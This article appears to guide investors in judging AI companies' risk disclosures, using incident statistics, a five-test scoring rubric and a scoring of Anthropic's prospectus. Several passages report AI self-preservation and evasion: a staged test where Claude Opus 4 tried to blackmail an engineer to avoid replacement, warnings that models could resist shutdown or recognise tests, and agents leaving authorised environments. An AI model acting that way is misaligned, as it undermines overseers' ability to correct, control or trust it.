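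In half of the cases (950), the company disclosed the risk neither before nor after the incident. Alphabet had already warned about harmful output when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. But when changes to Google's search engine that month cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, Alphabet mentioned no such risk before or after. Overall, companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

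Disclosure is improving, with the share of incidents whose risk companies never disclosed falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a company that warns about almost everything will usually have warned about whatever happens next. In a test that shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 54% of system failures had an earlier warning by chance alone, compared with 62% in the real data.

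Companies also rarely added anything to their warnings after an incident. In the 845 cases where they disclosed the risk both before and after, they left the passage unchanged 45% of the time and reworded it without adding anything about the risk 44% of the time. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

These results probably make the companies' disclosure look better than it is, because one general sentence about AI could count as a warning. The databases also rely on press coverage, so they miss incidents that journalists didn't report. The study leaves out private companies, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Omitting a warning isn't necessarily unlawful, since the risk may be immaterial.

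### Five tests for an answer

An investor can score a reply from 0 to 2 on each of five tests, for a total of up to 10.

| Test | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific | Any AI company could have written it | It describes this company's practice but names no model, person or event | It names the model, the event or the people responsible |
| Dated | No time given | A year, a condition or a word such as "recently" | The date of the event, or a deadline |
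| Quantified | No number | A number without the total or definition needed to interpret it | A number with both |
| Tied to a decision | Nothing about what the company did or would do | A process, or a decision without the reason for it | The finding, the decision that followed and who made it |
| Checkable | Only the company could know whether it is true | An outsider could check part of it, or check it later | A public document or a named outsider confirms it |

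Suppose an investor asks whether a safety test changed any release last year. "Safety is central to every release decision" scores 0. "Last year we delayed one model after safety testing" scores 4, with one point on every test except the last. An invented answer that scores 10 might read:

> We delayed the release of Model X from March to May 2026 because the model solved 12 of 40 cyberattack tasks, and our limit was 8. Our head of safety made the decision. The outside evaluator published the same scores on 2 June.

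Two people should score each reply separately and then compare their scores. The two researchers who labelled AI risks for Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues agreed between 82% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the category, so some disagreement is normal. If the scorers disagree about what a sentence means, the company should clarify it.

The total measures how informative an answer is, so an answer with a high total can still contain bad news. An investor should also be wary of any answer that scores 0 on the last test, whatever its total, because a company can supply precise dates and figures that nobody can verify.

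In September, Anthropic gave a fairly good answer about what it spends on safety. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that safety work took up roughly 6% of the company's computing for AI research in one sample week in July. The figure is specific and dated, so it gets two points on each of those tests. It gets one point for quantity, because a single week may be unusual and "safety work" can mean many things. It gets no points on the last two tests, because it isn't tied to a decision and outsiders can't see how Anthropic uses its computers. The total is 5. Giving a yearly average and defining "safety work" would raise it to 6, and also adding an outside check would raise it to 8.

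### Anthropic's prospectus, scored

Anthropic's prospectus, with 93 pages of risk factors, is the most extensive account of danger a frontier developer has given investors. In its best-known passage, the company says that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. The table shows scores for one passage on each of four subjects.

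| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | Specific | Dated | Quantified | Decision | Checkable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases | It makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough, and may fail to restrict the right capabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Testing | Its models now help with its research, so AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
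| Oversight | One share, controlled by the founders, carries 50.1% of the general vote | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Insurance | Insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The passage on releases that NDTV Profit reported earns its point because it identifies a decision. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* adds that Anthropic must decide when it has tested a model enough, but neither account defines "enough" or says who decides, and OpenAI could have written the same sentence about itself.

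The insurance passage earns a point because outsiders can check it with insurers, and an executive at the broker Aon has said much the same. But it describes the insurance market instead of Anthropic's own policies, so an investor still doesn't know whether the company has $100 million of cover or $10 billion.

The passage on oversight scores well because companies must describe the rights attached to their shares exactly, and anyone can check the description against the company's charter. It loses a point on dates because the founders' control ends when most of them have left, rather than on a fixed date. It loses another because the founders' shares decide shareholder votes, not whether a model goes on sale.

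These scores cover single passages, and Anthropic was more precise elsewhere in the filing. It disclosed that it had delayed a model's initial training by more than a month to better protect the model's weights, which gives a decision and the rough length of the delay. In the September draft that Wang and Soni described, Anthropic also admitted that models' possible awareness of its tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". That statement would score 3, with two points for being checkable, because Anthropic's system cards report how often models recognise tests.

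In its revised filing, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, but said only that a training run may take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to Financial Express. A shareholder would learn almost nothing from that description about the cost of a failed run.

### Why length is a poor measure

Risk factors fill 28% of Anthropic's prospectus and at most 15% of SpaceX's, based on page counts reported by Boston 25 News. Anthropic's run to more than 70,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, which would take most people about five hours to read. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an average of only 13 pages of risk factors in recent annual reports by Fortune 500 companies.

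Anthropic may have written more because AI is its whole business, because its lawyers were more cautious, or because it repeated itself. thezvi did find repetition and called such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he added that the parts that matter still deserve attention. Length can also hide information, because an investor is more likely to miss the training delay in 93 pages than in ten.

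SpaceX's 38 pages cover rockets and satellites as well as xAI's Grok models, which leaves even less room for AI. Investors could still learn more about releases from one passage that named a Grok model, the test it failed and the resulting delay than from the passage in Anthropic's table. They can compare the two documents fairly by scoring the best passage in each on the same four subjects. On releases, a SpaceX shareholder should look for an account of what happens when a Grok model reaches a danger threshold, because outside reviewers of xAI's safety framework found no procedure linking such a result to a release decision.

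### Candid, or too reassuring?

SEC chairman Paul Atkins discussed Anthropic's warning on CNBC in late September, when only the draft existed. "This is an unusual type of disclosure. I haven't seen it yet," he said, as Asianet Newsable reported. He added that SEC staff ask companies questions to draw out fuller disclosure. His remarks do not prove Anthropic's honesty, because he did not say whether the warning was complete.

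There is a good case that the filing is unusually candid. Wang and Soni wrote that few companies, if any, have told investors their technology could cause human extinction. Anthropic also warned that models could resist being shut down, and that its own models might copy their flaws into later ones in ways that are hard to detect. It disclosed an internal debate over whether its models have moral status. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

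thezvi thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot", along with its willingness to pay real costs for safety. One piece of evidence for this is how the filing handles belief. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic wrote that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns about catastrophic or existential risk. It did not say how likely it considers such a catastrophe, even though Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, had publicly given his own estimate of more than 10%.

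IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's prospectus applied its warning about "behaviour resembling blackmail" to advanced future systems and did not claim that Claude behaves this way now. But in May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described an artificial test in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In one version of the test, it did so in 84% of runs. Both documents can be accurate, because a staged test isn't ordinary use, but someone who read only the prospectus would underestimate the evidence of such behaviour.

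Both views have merit. Anthropic listed a wider range of dangers than investors normally see, but said little about how likely it thinks they are or what it would give up to avoid them. Information about likelihood and trade-offs is more useful for valuing a share than a list of dangers.

### Where to check a claim

The fifth test takes the most work. An investor can start by looking for the same fact in the company's own technical documents. If a company claims that outsiders test its models, its system cards should name them. Anthropic's risk report covers how the company monitors its staff's use of Claude Code and how it protects its model weights, so an investor can check a reply on either subject against it. The report also marks where one appendix is redacted, without revealing what it is about.

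Omissions in an answer are harder to spot than contradictions. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside commentary on the company's first risk report, found that the report left out several dangers. It proposed adding a section called "Risks Not Considered", with a sentence or two on why Anthropic left each one out. Investors could ask any developer for such a section. It would take little time to write, and experts could challenge the reasons.

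Agreement between two documents by the same company shows only that the company is consistent. Outside evaluators' reports are better evidence because the company didn't write them, but a few days of testing on a model that may recognise tests provides only limited evidence. Investors should compare the evaluator's conclusion with the company's summary of it and ask about any caveat the company left out.

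Court records can contain evidence that no company would volunteer. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified in 2025 that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo about Sam Altman's conduct. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a complaint, such as those the eight states filed against OpenAI, because a complaint presents one side's allegations. Many useful documents stay sealed, and a settlement can end a case before anyone testifies.

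Investors can check a company's answer against filings by its partners, who may have to disclose information that the company does not. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic, which had made none itself. Many probably mention it only in passing. But if a developer says it can easily cancel a computing contract, the supplier's filing may describe the terms differently.

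### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades. The table leaves out two of the six areas and the four companies based in China and France.

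| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies claim, has to assume that their official reports are truthful, and often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the gap between OpenAI's 2.28 points and Google DeepMind's 2.01 reflects a broad consensus or one harsh grader.

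The institute also campaigns, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The grades do not cover Microsoft or Amazon, and they are out of date on incidents because the institute stopped collecting evidence before the attack on Hugging Face and before the public learned of this summer's other breaches.

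The material behind the grades is more useful to an investor than the grades themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered the survey, which covers whistleblowing, outside testing and internal deployment, and the institute published their replies in full. An investor who writes to one of these companies with a similar question can compare its answer with its survey reply. xAI didn't reply to the survey, for the first time since the index began, and SpaceX shareholders could ask why.

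### How the fear of lawsuits changes an answer

Securities law encourages companies to write more warnings and to make each one vaguer. Buyers can sue if a prospectus wrongly omits a material danger, so lawyers have good reason to add warnings. Vague warnings such as "our safeguards may prove inadequate" are also safer than precise ones because they can't turn out to be false.

This seems to have happened with cybersecurity. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, earlier research found that companies that warned of cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. After the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed, and the link with later breaches weakened.

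Suppose 10% of companies have a serious weakness. If 90% of those companies warn about it and only 20% of the others do, a company that warns has a 33% chance of having the weakness. If lawyers persuade 95% of the companies with the weakness and 90% of the others to warn, that chance falls to 10.5%. Investors then learn almost nothing from a warning, because the chance was already 10% without one.

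Liability can also make companies more open, because describing something that has already happened as only a possibility may mislead investors. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of autonomous AI having unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's account of the September 2025 hacking campaign gives the month, a product and a rough number of targets.

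Employees' public statements add to this pressure. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI observed that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that officers and directors would now have to sign what the company said about it. If they had left the danger out of the filing after Hubinger's public estimate, shareholders could have used the discrepancy against them. This may be why Anthropic attributed the concern to people inside and outside the company. That wording discloses the worry without adopting anyone's estimate.

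Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from admitting their systems' limits, and they favour more specific SEC rules. The cybersecurity example suggests that those rules should require particular facts, because companies can respond to general guidance by just adding general warnings. Investors' letters should also request particular facts, such as how many times an agent left its authorised environment last year, because a company can answer a broad question about the risks from autonomous agents with a list of possibilities.

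### When an answer fails

A low score shows what to ask next, so the follow-up can be one sentence for each failed test:

- Specific: "Which model does this describe?"
- Dated: "When did this happen, or by when will it?"
- Quantified: "How many, out of how many?"
- Tied to a decision: "What did you do differently as a result, and who decided?"
- Checkable: "Who outside the company has seen the evidence?"

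The investor should give the company a few weeks to reply and send competitors the same questions. If OpenAI publishes a figure that Google calls too sensitive to disclose, Google's objection is much less convincing. Comparing replies also protects a company that frankly reports bad news, because the investor can see which competitors didn't answer.

If the second reply is no better, the investor should treat the matter as unknown and allow for both good and bad possibilities in valuing the shares. It should not assume the worst, because cautious lawyers may keep even a careful company from saying more. An investor who is free to sell can hold less of a company whose risks it cannot estimate. An index fund cannot, but it can publish its scores every year so that other shareholders see whether the answers improve.

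When the next annual reports come out, shareholders can compare their wording with that of reports published before an incident. Alphabet's report for 2026 is due early next year. If its risk factors describe a breach like the one Google confirmed in September only as something that could happen, shareholders should ask why.
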